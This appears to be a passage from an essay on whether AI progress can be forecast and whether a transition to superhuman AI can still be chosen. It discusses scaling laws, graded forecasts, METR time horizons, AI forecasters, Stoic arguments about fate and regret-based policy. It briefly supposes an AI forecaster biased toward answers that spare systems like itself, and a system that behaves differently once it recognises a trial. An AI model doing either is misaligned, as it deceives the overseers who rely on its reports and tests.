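Popper's reason for the second step was that people can't know today what they will discover only tomorrow. Alasdair MacIntyre illustrated this in *After Virtue* (1981) with someone in the Stone Age who predicts that a person will invent the wheel within ten years. When a friend asks what a wheel is, the forecaster has to describe a rim, spokes and a hub, and describing them amounts to inventing the wheel, so there is nothing left to predict.

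Popper's argument, like the copying argument in chess, applies only to forecasts that spell out the content of what they predict. The Stone Age forecaster could have said that within ten years somebody would find a way for one person to move a load that now takes four, without describing how the invention would work. Forecasts of a discovery's timing or consequences, or of how fast a field will improve, can also leave out the content. Popper accepted many social predictions and rejected only those about developments that depend on new knowledge. The course of AI depends on new knowledge, so his argument is a reason to expect that it will be hard to forecast, but it doesn't prove that every forecast will fail.

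Ajeya Cotra's 2020 forecast of when AI would transform the world depended on how much companies would spend on training, how much computing a dollar would buy, and how quickly better algorithms would reduce the computing needed. In a retrospective quoted in a comment on *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, the blogger Scott Alexander judges that Cotra and Tom Davidson, who did related work, came close on spending and the price of computing. But algorithms improved by 200 per cent a year, instead of the 30 per cent they had assumed.

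The retrospective attributes the error to an ordinary mistake, relying mainly on one study of an old image-recognition task on which researchers had already made most of the easy gains. Popper might have expected an error here, because new ideas matter most in algorithms. But better data might have given a more accurate rate of progress without telling anyone what the new algorithms would be.

### Smooth loss, uneven scores

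Some things about future models are very predictable. A language model first learns by predicting the next word of a text, and its *training loss* is a measure of how badly it does this on average. Loss usually follows a *scaling law*, a formula such as

L(C) = E + A · C^(−α),

where C is the computing power used in training, E is the loss that no model can avoid, and A and α are constants. If α is 0.05, each tenfold increase in computing power cuts the avoidable part of the loss by about 11 per cent. Engineers can estimate the constants from small, cheap models and then predict the loss of an expensive one before they train it. A likely reason why this works is that loss averages over billions of words, so sudden gains in particular skills hardly show.

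Customers want a model that can do a particular task, though, and task scores can behave quite differently from loss. Suppose an answer is 20 words long and counts as correct only if every word is right. If a model gets each word right 80 per cent of the time, independently, it will get about 1 per cent of the answers right. At 90 per cent per word it will get 12 per cent right, and at 99 per cent, 82 per cent. Steady improvement on each word looks like a sudden leap in the task score, which researchers call *emergence*.

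Giving credit for each correct word would make this curve smoother. But *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026), a review of such methods, reports that a careful choice of measure reduces the irregularity without removing it. On some tasks, larger models do worse than smaller ones, and on others scores fall and then rise as models grow. Multiple-choice scores also depend on how much probability a model gives to the particular wrong answers offered, which can't be determined from its average loss.

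Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined existing data to find out how often task performance can be predicted from loss. After a suitable transformation, the results closely fitted a straight line in only 39 per cent of cases. The share of predictable tasks could be higher, because some tasks might follow another regular curve. But they also found that apparently harmless changes to an experiment could completely change the trend, which would spoil a forecast based on any kind of curve.

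*Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024) describes earlier findings that total benchmark scores were predictable while scores on individual tasks were noisy. It also cites a claim that nobody can reliably forecast performance on a task until some model does better than chance on it. If that is right, a developer whose small models all fail at some dangerous task can't tell from those failures how large a model would have to be to succeed.

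Loss predicts ability well across model sizes and designs as long as the training data stay the same, according to a 2025 result that *Small-Scale Experiments* calls remarkable. This helps a company plan a bigger version of the same model, but it is less useful to outsiders, who rarely know the loss or the data.

### Forecasts for 2025 and 2026

Outsiders mostly extrapolate from published scores. Around the start of 2025, 421 people answered a survey by the AI Digest, a website about AI progress. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares their median forecasts for the end of the year with what happened:

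| Measure | When asked | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine-learning problems (RE-Bench, where human experts score 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| Fixing real software faults (SWE-bench Verified) | 55%, soon 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Hacking competitions (Cybench) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| Simple computer tasks (OSWorld) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Very hard mathematics (FrontierMath) | 2%, soon 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
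| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who name technology as the country's main problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% |

Two of the benchmark forecasts were almost exact, and only the one for Cybench was badly wrong. The revenue forecast was too low by nearly half. It started from an outdated figure, but Epoch AI calculates that threefold growth from the correct figure, $6.4 billion, would still have given only $19.2 billion. Threefold growth was at the high end of what respondents assumed, and revenue grew almost fivefold. Respondents underestimated this growth even though half of them expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030.

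The survey also asked whether OpenAI would raise its ratings of how dangerous its models were. The median respondent gave a 60 per cent chance for cybersecurity, 65 per cent for autonomy and 30 per cent for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. All three ratings rose. Counting only the event itself, these forecasts have a Brier score of 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 from answering 50 per cent every time. This is little evidence of skill, though three related questions are too few to show that the respondents lacked it.

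The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) regularly surveys a panel of AI experts and *superforecasters*, people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments. In late 2025 the median expert predicted that the best model would solve 14 per cent of a set of hard programming problems in 2026, and 33 per cent by the end of 2030. FRI's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that GPT-5.2 reached the 2030 figure within weeks of the survey closing. A reader pointed out that the set had only 15 problems, so the model had solved five.

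The panel was too cautious again in spring 2026, when the Forecasting Research Institute asked about software tasks that a model completes 80 per cent of the time. The longest such tasks then took a skilled person about an hour and a half. The median expert expected this to rise to 3.4 hours by the end of the year. According to the institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model reached 3.1 hours on 8 May, before the survey had closed.

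The Forecasting Research Institute held a forecasting tournament for 169 people in 2022, and 38 of its questions had answers by mid-2025. *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate. Both groups underestimated progress in AI but overestimated progress in climate technology.

### Grading AI 2027

Some well-known forecasts of AI predicted faster progress than occurred. In April 2025 the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, published *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario in which AI systems take over programming and then AI research, and become superintelligent within a year. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, published in early 2026, the group estimated that measurable progress in 2025 had run at about 65 per cent of the scenario's pace. At that rate, a change that takes 12 months in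 the scenario would take about 18.

OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion. But its valuation reached $500 billion in October, when the prediction was June, and the best model in mid-2025 scored 74.5 per cent on SWE-bench Verified, below the predicted 85 per cent.

The 65 per cent figure depends on how you average. The group first averaged within categories, because 7 of its 15 predictions concerned computing power. A simple average of all 15 is 75 per cent, and the median is 84 per cent. One comparison also depends on which version of the forecast you use. The length of programming task that models could handle grew at 0.66 times the pace shown in a graph the group had published, but that graph contained an error. Task length grew at 1.04 times the pace predicted by a central run of the group's own forecasting model.

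Later in 2026, AI Futures Project raised its grade to between 70 and 90 per cent. Actual progress may have caught up a little, but the group had also dropped some old predictions from the calculation, including those about benchmarks in mid-2025, one of which was the SWE-bench prediction it had missed. The group said its largest numerical error was about how much the public would care about AI. It also found no sign that China had merged its AI projects and prioritised acquiring computing power, as the scenario had predicted for mid-2026.

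The group deserves credit for making predictions precise enough to be proved wrong. But the people grading the scenario also wrote it, and so far they have graded only its opening. The automation of AI research and the rise of superintelligence come later, and a good score on 2025 revenue is weak evidence that the scenario is right about them.

### A trend that outgrew its tasks

Many of these forecasts rely on METR's *time horizon*. METR records how long skilled people take to do various software tasks, then finds the length of task that a model completes half the time. In METR's table of January 2026, this was 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, released in 2023, and 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, released in late 2025. (A later correction reduced the values for recent models by up to 20 per cent.)

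The horizon has grown roughly exponentially, so a forecaster needs only a starting point and a doubling time, but the doubling time is hard to choose. METR estimated it at about seven months for 2019 to 2025, but at 89 days for the period since 2024. A horizon of 320 minutes would grow in a year to about 17 hours at the slower rate and 92 hours at the faster one.

By May 2026, METR could no longer tell which of the two extrapolations was closer, even though they had just moved far enough apart to test. It estimated the Mythos preview's time horizon at 16 hours or more, but warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable because it had too few tasks that long. Longer tasks would help, but they are expensive because somebody has to pay skilled people to spend days or weeks on each one.

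Even a perfect measurement of the horizon wouldn't show when AI systems will replace programmers. The AI Futures Project now gives more weight to *uplift*, the factor by which AI speeds up programming. Its simplest model assumes that uplift minus 1 doubles at a steady rate. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the group, estimated that uplift was 2 in mid-2026 and that each doubling takes five months. He also estimated that uplift would have to reach 20 before a company would rather lose its human programmers than its AI. Uplift minus 1 would therefore have to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. If uplift were instead 1.1, the same calculation would give 38 months. An uplift of 1.1 is within the range METR found in a study, though METR considers that study biased downwards.

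Forecasts based on time horizon, uplift and revenue gave similar dates, which the group found somewhat encouraging. The group also admitted that its members might have unconsciously chosen numbers that confirmed what they already believed.

### Dates that move

Forecasts of a single distant event are harder to grade because the event hasn't happened, but people can study how the forecasts change. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) notes that the median date AI researchers gave for artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a system as capable as people in all areas, moved from 2061 in a survey published in 2018 to 2047 in one from 2023. It leaves open whether the researchers had learned from events or were following an old habit of placing AGI 15 to 25 years away. That habit doesn't explain the 2061 date, which was more than 40 years away at the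 time.

Forecast dates have also moved back and forth. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), a forecaster at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, cut his estimated chance of fully automated AI research by the start of 2029 from 25 to about 15 per cent. The AI Futures Project also pushed back its dates that year. Then new models exceeded expectations, and by spring 2026 Kokotajlo's median for automated programming had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, according to the project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026).

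On the forecasting website Metaculus, the median date for "weakly general" AI, a single system that can pass a short list of tests, moved later between 2025 and 2026, and was August 2028 as of July 2026. For a more demanding kind of AGI, *Situational awareness a two year scorecard* gives a Metaculus median of 2033 as of February. The median expert on FRI's panel chose 2050, assuming AGI arrives this century, but FRI's definition requires a system to outperform top professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation.

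A later median forecast doesn't always mean that progress has been disappointing. Someone who gives an event a 20 per cent chance of happening each year will always put the median date about three years away. Each year that the event doesn't happen, that date moves a year later, even though the forecaster's opinion of the technology hasn't changed.

### What do the errors share?

Forecasts of AI have erred in both directions. FRI's panel underestimated how fast AI would improve at programming problems, while *AI 2027* predicted that most things would happen sooner than they did. The AI Digest's respondents underestimated how fast revenue would grow but overestimated how fast public concern would. Moving every date earlier, or every date later, would therefore not have corrected all these forecasts.

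Several of the largest errors each came from one wrong number in an otherwise reasonable calculation, such as the rate at which algorithms improve or revenue grows. Growth compounds, so an error in the rate throws the forecast further off each year. Forecasters can limit the harm by giving a range for each number instead of a single guess, but they also have to know which number matters most. Cotra had said that algorithmic progress was the part she was least sure of.

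People also forecast AI capabilities more often than their effects on society. Five of the seven measures in the table above are benchmarks, and the median forecasts for the other two were wrong by factors of about two and three. Epoch AI thinks one reason is a lack of good data on real-world effects. Benchmarks have fixed questions and published scores, but there is no such scale for public concern, and the AI Futures Project wonders whether it chose the wrong survey. Effects also depend on how customers and governments respond, and benchmarks don't measure that.

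### Borrowing a machine's foresight

People might do better by asking an AI system. An AI forecaster first won the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal contest on questions about world events, on 5 September 2026. Two other AI systems were in the top five, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. These systems are mostly language models with added research software. In *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), a human forecaster who works with one of the companies that make these systems estimates that they can do a week of his research in half an hour. For one question, a system read Ethiopian election results in Amharic.

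*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) compares ten professional Metaculus forecasters with a team of the ten best AI forecasters. On a scale where zero is a tie, the AI team scored −20.03 in the second quarter of 2025, −1.25 in spring 2026 and −0.26 in summer 2026. The last gap is far too small to show that people are still ahead. But people took the top four places in the individual ranking, and a team of all 274 AI forecasters scored −12.08.

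Most questions in these contests have answers within months. The same is true of the questions resolved so far on ForecastBench, where FRI found AI systems level with superforecasters in July, according to *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* by Good Judgment, which sells human forecasts and so has an interest in the matter. It is also unclear how much further anyone can improve. *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* raises the possibility that the best human forecasters are already close to the limit of how predictable world events are, in which case AI forecasters will soon stop improving too.

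If AI forecasters become much better than people, nobody will be able to predict the probabilities they give, because by the copying argument anyone who could would be just as good a forecaster. But people can still score the forecasts afterwards and bet on the system with the best record, as they bet on Deep Blue. AI systems can therefore help people answer short-term questions about elections or prices better than they could unaided.

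An AI system that has predicted a thousand elections and prices has no record on the arrival of superintelligence, so trusting it there means assuming that its skill carries over to a new kind of question. Asking several systems may not help much, because most use models from the same few companies and could make the same mistakes. A system might also have a stake in the answer if the question is whether to restrict systems like itself. Popper's argument applies to machines too, so an AI forecaster can't describe discoveries that neither it nor anyone else has made yet.

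People choosing a policy also need conditional forecasts, which are forecasts of what will happen if they make a particular choice. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) lists these among the things AI forecasters have yet to prove they can do. Conditional forecasts are hard to score because only one of the conditions comes true. A government could ask what would happen if it paused AI development and what would happen if it didn't, but it could check only one of the answers.

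## If the outcome of a transition can be foreseen, can it still be chosen?

Bostrom pointed out in 1998 that if Vinge was right that nobody could foresee anything beyond the singularity, people would have no reason to try to make it go well.

A perfect forecast seems as unhelpful as complete ignorance. Suppose a reliable forecaster says the transition to superhuman AI will certainly end well. A government that believes this may wonder why it should pay for safety research. The research would seem equally pointless if the forecaster had said the transition would certainly end badly. Greek philosophers were already arguing about this problem in the third century BC.

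### The idle argument

Cicero's *On Fate*, which the website Logic Museum reproduces in Latin and English, describes what philosophers called the idle argument:

1. If fate has settled that you will recover from this illness, you will recover whether or not you call a doctor.
2. If fate has settled that you won't recover, you won't recover whether or not you call a doctor.
3. Fate has settled one or the other.
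4. So there is no point in calling a doctor.

The Idle Argument got its name because anyone who accepted it would never do anything. Cicero notes that it doesn't depend on fate, since the reasoning is the same if you replace "fate has settled" with "it has always been true".

The Stoic philosopher Chrysippus argued that some things will happen whatever you do, but others can happen only if something else does too. If Milo is going to wrestle at Olympia, it doesn't follow that he will wrestle whether or not he has an opponent. Similarly, you may be going to recover because you are going to call a doctor. Chrysippus called such pairs of events co-fated.

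Thinking can be one of these events. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ancient Theories of Freedom and Determinism* gives the example of someone who considers a job offer carefully and then accepts it. Even if earlier causes had settled the decision, this person might not have accepted without thinking about it. Likewise, "if I don't seek treatment, I will die" can be true of a patient who is certain to seek treatment and recover. So even if a forecast that the AI transition will end well were certain, it would be no reason to cancel safety research, because the research may be what makes the forecast true.

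Carneades, a later critic of the Stoics, objected that if earlier causes settle everything, they also settle whether you call the doctor, so nothing is in your power. He held that no earlier causes determine our voluntary actions, and concluded that not even the god Apollo could have foretold that Oedipus would kill his father.

Chrysippus showed that an action can affect the result even if somebody could have predicted both, which is enough to give you a reason to act. He didn't show that you could have acted differently, and philosophers still disagree about whether freedom requires that ability.

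The worry still comes up in discussions of AI. In Véliz and Green's 2026 podcast *Prophecy*, the Oxford philosopher Carissa Véliz says that if you knew the future perfectly, your fate would be sealed. Chrysippus could reply that if your fate were sealed, earlier causes would have sealed it, whether or not anybody knew.

### What a chooser needs to know

Chrysippus's reply depends on the difference between what will happen and what would happen under each choice. Suppose a forecaster thinks that a good outcome has a probability of 0.7 if governments slow AI development and 0.4 if they don't, and that there is a 0.2 chance that they will slow it. The overall probability of a good outcome is

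0.2 × 0.7 + 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.46.

The figures 0.7 and 0.4 are conditional forecasts, and they give a government a strong reason to slow development. The figure of 0.46 is an unconditional forecast, and it is no help with the decision, because forecasters with opposite views about slowing could all arrive at it:

| Forecaster's view of slowing | Good outcome if slowed | Good outcome if not | Overall, with a 0.2 chance of slowing |
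|---|---|---|---|
| It helps | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.46 |
| It makes no difference | 0.46 | 0.46 | 0.46 |
| It does harm | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.46 |

The overall figure can also change when nobody has learned anything about the technology. If an election raises the chance of a slowdown from 0.2 to 0.6, the first forecaster's figure rises from 0.46 to 0.58. Surveys that ask experts for the overall probability of an AI catastrophe have this problem. Each answer includes a guess about politics, so two experts who give very different answers may still agree about what governments should do.

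Conditional forecasts can mislead too, if they describe what usually accompanies a choice instead of what the choice causes. For example, people who call a doctor are more likely to die soon than people who don't, mostly because they are already ill.

Suppose there is an even chance that advanced AI will be hard to control. If it is, slowing down raises the chance of a good outcome from 20 to 40 per cent. If it is easy to control, slowing down raises the chance from 80 to 90 per cent. Governments can partly tell which situation they are in, and they slow down in 80 per cent of the hard cases but only 20 per cent of the easy ones. Good outcomes will then follow 50 per cent of slowdowns, compared with 68 per cent of the cases without one. Slowing down looks harmful, even though it helps in both situations. A government that can't tell which situation it is in needs to compare its chance of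 a good outcome if it slows down, which is 65 per cent, with its chance if it doesn't, which is 50 per cent.

In the simple sum above, the overall forecast can be 100 per cent in two ways. Both conditional forecasts may be 100 per cent, in which case slowing makes no difference to whether the outcome is good. Or the forecaster may be certain which choice governments will make and certain that it will turn out well. Chrysippus's patient is an example of the second case, since he is sure to recover only because he is sure to call the doctor. An onlooker can easily believe this, but it is strange for the patient to believe it while he is still deciding whether to call.

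### Predicting a choice while making it

A decision, like a prediction, gives you a view of your own future. *Prediction and Decision* (2026), a paper for the Aristotelian Society, points out that when you decide, this view comes from your reasons for acting, not from evidence about what is likely. In its example, neuroscientists put a chip in your brain that controls your thoughts and behaviour. They tell you they plan to send you for a walk at lunchtime, and you believe them. You can now predict that you will go for a walk, but you haven't decided to.

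Some philosophers think you can't rationally predict an action while you are deciding whether to do it. In *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction*, Levi (2007) separates a weak version of this thesis from a strong one. The weak version is that while you are choosing, you must treat every option as a serious possibility, so you can't be certain which one you will take. The strong version is that you shouldn't give your options any probabilities at all.

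Levi argues for the strong version by considering bets. Suppose you are choosing between red and white wine and prefer red. Somebody offers you a bet that pays £10 if you choose red. You can win by ordering the wine you wanted anyway, so you should be willing to pay up to £10 for the bet. If the price you would pay measures your probability that you will choose red, you are certain that you will. But then white isn't a serious possibility, and red is your only option. The same reasoning applies to every decision, so principles of rational choice would never have any options to reject.

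These prices don't behave like probabilities either. Suppose having red wine instead of white is worth £1 to you. You should be willing to pay up to £9 for a bet that pays £10 if you choose white, since you could win it by choosing white. The two prices imply probabilities of 100 per cent for red and 90 per cent for white, although you will choose only one.

In *Does Practical Deliberation Crowd Out Self-Prediction?*, Rabinowicz objected that you might be willing to bet on red *and* order it, but not to make the bet on its own. If you had any doubt that you would order red, you might not want to risk the money. Levi replied that there is no room for this doubt if the order is under your control, and that if it isn't, you are no longer deliberating about it.

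Levi seems right that people's bets on their own choices don't measure belief. If a jockey can decide to lose, his bets on his own race are a poor guide to how likely he thinks he is to win. But he may still have an opinion about the result. Levi himself accepts that people could have probabilities for their own options without contradicting themselves, but he objects that these probabilities would be useless for deciding.

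The philosopher Alan Hájek thinks people plainly do have probabilities for their own choices while they are still deliberating. In 1977, Wolfgang Spohn wrote that probably anyone would find it absurd to assign probabilities to things they can bring about as they please. Hájek quotes this in *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction* and answers, "I don't." While you are still reading the wine list, you can tell that you are more likely to have red wine than to have red wine followed by port, and much more likely to do either than to drink petrol. If you are weighing two job offers and one university raises its salary by $10,000, it is natural to think you have become more likely to accept that offer, even if you haven't decided.

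Hájek also argues that a ban on assigning probabilities to your own choices would rule out probabilities for other things. Suppose you are choosing between a holiday in Italy and one in Iraq, and you know that your wife will worry if and only if you choose Iraq. If you can't give a probability to choosing Iraq, you can't give one to her worrying. Or suppose you use evidence to judge how likely an unnamed person is to make each of several choices, then discover that the person is you. It would be odd if you then had to give up those probabilities.

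*Does deliberation limit prediction?* (2019) places the decision theorist James Joyce on Hájek's side. Joyce accepts that people can have beliefs about what they will do, but thinks those beliefs needn't follow the evidence an onlooker would use. If you always order red wine, your friends may be 90 per cent sure that you will order it again, but you can become sure that you will order white simply by deciding to.

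The weak version is enough for steering a transition, which raises only the question of certainty. A government that is still deciding whether to slow AI development, and thinks its decision will determine whether the outcome is good, can't also be certain of the outcome. It can become certain once it has decided, and an onlooker may be certain earlier. So while someone is still choosing, they can't rationally hold a forecast that seems to leave them nothing to choose.

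### Does this apply to a society?

Levi's thesis doesn't stop the members of a society from predicting what it will do, because a society doesn't deliberate as one person does. Levi allows people to give probabilities to anything they don't control, and any one voter, engineer or minister controls very little of an AI transition. Each of them can give a slowdown a 20 per cent chance, even if they give no probability to how they will vote.

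However, a group can't make a joint decision if all its members treat it as something to predict. A parliament that meets to decide whether to slow AI development has to treat a slowdown as a real option. Its members may still want to know whether other countries will follow, but the 20 per cent chance that they themselves will pass the law is not a reason to vote for or against it.

A government also has to predict what its successors will choose. Suppose the chance of a good outcome is 60 per cent if the government slows AI development now. If it waits, the chance is 80 per cent if a later government slows development and 30 per cent if none does. Waiting is better only if the probability of a later slowdown is above 60 per cent. A politician who compared slowing now only with the 80 per cent case would choose to wait, even if a later slowdown was unlikely.

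The philosopher Katia Vavova describes the thesis as the claim that, when you deliberate, it isn't rational to take into account predictions about what you are likely to do. This would be bad advice if it covered later choices. A smoker deciding whether to buy a packet of cigarettes should consider how many she will probably smoke.

### When nobody can tell which option is better

Bostrom's argument about complete ignorance still needs an answer. In her paper *Cluelessness* (2016), the Oxford philosopher Hilary Greaves distinguished two kinds of ignorance about the distant effects of actions.

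*Simple cluelessness* affects almost everything we do. Helping someone across a road delays a few cars, which may change when some people get home, which children they conceive and perhaps whether a dictator is born in 200 years. But you have no more reason to expect a dictator if you help than if you don't. Greaves argues that such possibilities cancel out when you compare the expected results, so you can decide based on the effects you can foresee.

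*Complex cluelessness* is harder to deal with. It arises when you have specific reasons to expect large effects in both directions and no good way to weigh them. For example, distributing malaria bed nets saves lives, but it may also change the population's size for generations. There are serious arguments that this would be good and others that it would be bad, so you can't assume the good and bad effects cancel out.

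If Vinge's wall were completely opaque, people would face simple cluelessness about everything behind it, and Bostrom would be right that they had no grounds for trying to improve the world after the singularity. But they could still choose based on the effects they could foresee before the singularity, such as who loses a job or whether an accident during development kills people. Complete ignorance of the distant future would make their decision easier, provided they were equally ignorant about every option.

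The actual situation is closer to complex cluelessness. Slowing AI development would give researchers more time to make systems safe. It might also let a less careful competitor take the lead. Suppose that slowing raises the chance of a good outcome by 20 percentage points if rivals slow down too, and lowers it by 20 points if they don't. If p is the probability that they do, the expected change in points is

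20p − 20(1 − p) = 40p − 20.

If reasonable estimates of p run from 0.3 to 0.7, the expected change runs from a loss of 8 points to a gain of 8. An improvement that made slowing one point better in every case would shift that range to between a loss of 7 and a gain of 9, which still wouldn't settle the choice, though it would if the two options were exactly equal. Better information about the rivals would help much more. An inspection system that raised the lowest reasonable estimate of p above 0.5 would settle the choice without anyone having to predict the world after superintelligence.

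### Keeping options open

Waiting for better information can make a choice harder to carry out. In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge argued that when a technology is new, people can easily change it but can't foresee why they should. By the time they see the need, changing it has become expensive, difficult and slow. One of his examples was the car. In the early 1900s, a British royal commission thought the most serious problem with cars was the dust they threw up from untarred roads.

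Collingridge recommended decisions that people can easily correct when they turn out to be wrong, since he thought better forecasts wouldn't solve this problem. A simple example shows why correctable decisions can work. Suppose there is a 60 per cent chance that a technology will do 100 units of good and a 40 per cent chance that it will do 100 units of harm. Adopting it irreversibly has an expected value of 20. Running a trial first reduces the value by 10 units, but lets people stop before any harm is done if the trial reveals the problem. If the trial is certain to reveal a problem that exists, the expected value is 0.6 × 100 − 10, or 50. If it has only a 50 per cent chance of doing so, the expected value is 30. In this example, a trial is better than immediate adoption as long as that chance is above 25 per cent.

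This method requires some foresight, though less than predicting the whole course of a technology. People must know which steps they can reverse, and delay can also do irreversible harm. Patients may die while regulators test a drug that would have saved them. For AI, a trial also has to reveal the danger before the system can do harm, and a system that recognises that it is in a trial may behave differently afterwards.

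Another method is to look for a choice that would be tolerable in every situation. Savage, the statistician who wrote about betting on the digits of π, proposed comparing options by *regret*, the difference between the result you get and the best result you could have had in the same situation. Here is an invented example:

| Policy | Chance of a good outcome if rivals slow down | If they don't | Largest regret |
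|---|---|---|---|
| Develop AI quickly | 50% | 50% | 20 points |
| Slow down regardless | 70% | 30% | 20 points |
| Slow down only while inspectors confirm that rivals do | 65% | 48% | 5 points |

The last policy is never the best, but never more than five points worse. Someone can choose it without any opinion about what rivals will do. They still need the conditional forecasts in the table, and their list of situations must include the ones that matter, because a policy with low regret in every listed situation could do terribly in one that nobody included.

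Véliz similarly advises businesses to concentrate on preparation instead of prediction. This makes sense for a company that can keep spare stock to guard against many kinds of shortage. It is harder to prepare for a system that might find a strategy nobody has imagined, although some precautions, such as being able to switch it off, may help against many strategies.

### Inevitable, or a choice?

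Vinge thought competition made superhuman intelligence unavoidable if it was possible at all. He argued that even if every government were terrified of it, a law against it would just ensure that someone else got it first.

The economist Daron Acemoglu disagrees with people in the industry who treat powerful AI as inevitable. In *AI's biggest secret* (2026), he argues that the missing word is "choice". He listed four choices in the original version of the essay, published in Prospect (2025). Developers can try to build AGI or make tools for people, automate jobs or give workers new abilities, and build general-purpose models or specialised ones. Countries can compete over AI or partly cooperate.

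Acemoglu argues from the history of computing that the alternatives are technically possible. In 1960 the computer scientist J. C. R. Licklider hoped that people and computers would think together as partners. Work in that spirit led to the mouse, hyperlinks and the internet. Acemoglu thinks companies now prefer automation partly because they know how to make money from it and partly because they believe machines should surpass people. He proposes taxing digital advertising, paying people for data and ending tax rules that favour machines over workers. In their book *Power and Progress*, as quoted in Behavioral Scientist's *A Conversation with Simon Johnson about Technology and Prosperity*, he and Simon Johnson write that whether new technologies bring widespread prosperity is "an economic, social, and political choice".

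One of Acemoglu's premises in 2025 was that the industry was having difficulty making money from general-purpose models, but the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI grew almost fivefold that year. This growth makes the alternatives harder to choose, though it doesn't refute his claim that society has a choice.

Acemoglu and Vinge are also partly talking about different things. Vinge claims that superhuman intelligence will arrive, while Acemoglu is mainly concerned with what kind of AI people build and who benefits. The Stoics compared people to a dog tied to a cart, which can trot along willingly or be dragged. Vinge thought people had more influence than that, because they could affect how the singularity begins.

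Whether something is inevitable also depends on who is choosing. Suppose ten companies each have an independent 5 per cent chance per year of building a superhuman system. The chance that at least one will succeed within ten years is 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or 99.4 per cent. If one company stops trying, the chance is still 99.0 per cent, but if nine stop, it falls to 40 per cent. Managers at each company could therefore call the technology inevitable and be right about the effect of stopping alone, even though an agreement among the companies could make it much less likely.

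In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September 2026, Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, called for outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordination across the industry on the pace of progress, and cooperation between countries. Anthropic committed on its own only to the evaluators, a commitment OpenAI promised to match. A company can accept evaluators without its rivals' agreement, which coordination requires. By shelving GPT-6.1 Astra, OpenAI showed that a company can hold back a model it has already built. That would be evidence of control over the technology as a whole only if rivals didn't soon release something similar.

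Véliz is suspicious of executives who say that everyone will use AI for everything. She thinks most public predictions are "power plays in disguise", and borrows the philosopher Hannah Arendt's example of a murderer who predicts that his victim will be dead tomorrow. The sensible response is to rescue the victim rather than debate the forecast. The comparison fits a company that predicts what it is about to build, but fits less well when the forecaster has nothing to sell or is warning about something they want to prevent. In either case, the forecaster's motives can't show that the forecast is false.

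Vinge's side of the dispute would gain support if separate groups kept reaching the same abilities within months of one another, and if restrictions in one country merely moved the work elsewhere. Acemoglu's side would be stronger if countries with the same knowledge built very different kinds of AI, or if useful and affordable systems remained unbuilt for decades because people had decided against them.

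Earlier technologies provide evidence that societies can choose whether to use a technology, but also that agreements to give one up can fail. France gets most of its electricity from nuclear reactors, while Italy closed its last ones in 1990 after a referendum. Nobody is known to have cloned a person, although scientists cloned a sheep in 1996. But the Soviet Union signed the 1972 treaty banning biological weapons and then secretly expanded its programme. Limits on training the largest AI models could be easier to enforce than that treaty, because the huge data centres required are easier to find than a biological laboratory, but AI also offers far greater profits than human cloning, which gives companies and countries more reason to resist limits.

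Both sides can make claims that no evidence could refute. People who say superhuman AI is inevitable, without giving a date, can answer every delay by saying it will still come, and those who say society has a choice can blame every failure to change course on a lack of political will. To make their claims testable, both sides have to specify who is choosing, what they could do and by when it would make a difference. For example, if a large economy adopted the taxes and data payments Acemoglu proposes, and its companies still built the same systems at the same speed five years later, that would count against his view that these policies can change the direction of AI.

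## What happens to a forecast when people act on it?

Publishing a forecast may make it wrong, because a society that can still change course may do so in response. In the extreme case, people change course simply to prove the forecaster wrong.

### The paradox of predictability

Jenann Ismael's *Determinism, Counterpredictive Devices, and the Impossibility of Laplacean Intelligences* (2019) describes a box with a red light and a green light. If you tell the box which light it is about to turn on, it turns on the other one. Such a box is easy to build. In a universe where the laws of nature and the facts about the past settle everything that happens later, a perfect predictor that knows all those laws and facts should be able to work out which light will come on. But if it has to tell the box first, its prediction will be wrong. Philosophers call this the *paradox of predictability*.

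In *An Essential Unpredictability in Human Behavior*, Scriven (1965) argued that a person could falsify a prediction even if the predictor keeps it secret. The person in his example knows everything the predictor knows and cares more about falsifying the prediction than about which option they end up with.

1. Suppose the predictor's information implies that the chooser will pick option A.
2. The chooser has the same information, and enough time to reach the same conclusion before he has to choose.
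3. He then picks something else.
4. So the information implies either a false prediction or no prediction at all.

The chooser could also pick at random. With n options, the predictor would then guess right one time in n. Working out the prediction and doing something else removes that chance, so if surprising the predictor is worth u to the chooser, this strategy is worth u/n more than picking at random. The gain is u/2 with two options and u/100 with a hundred. Predicting percentages doesn't help the predictor either, because if it concludes that the chooser will turn left 70 per cent of the time, he can turn left 30 per cent of the time instead.

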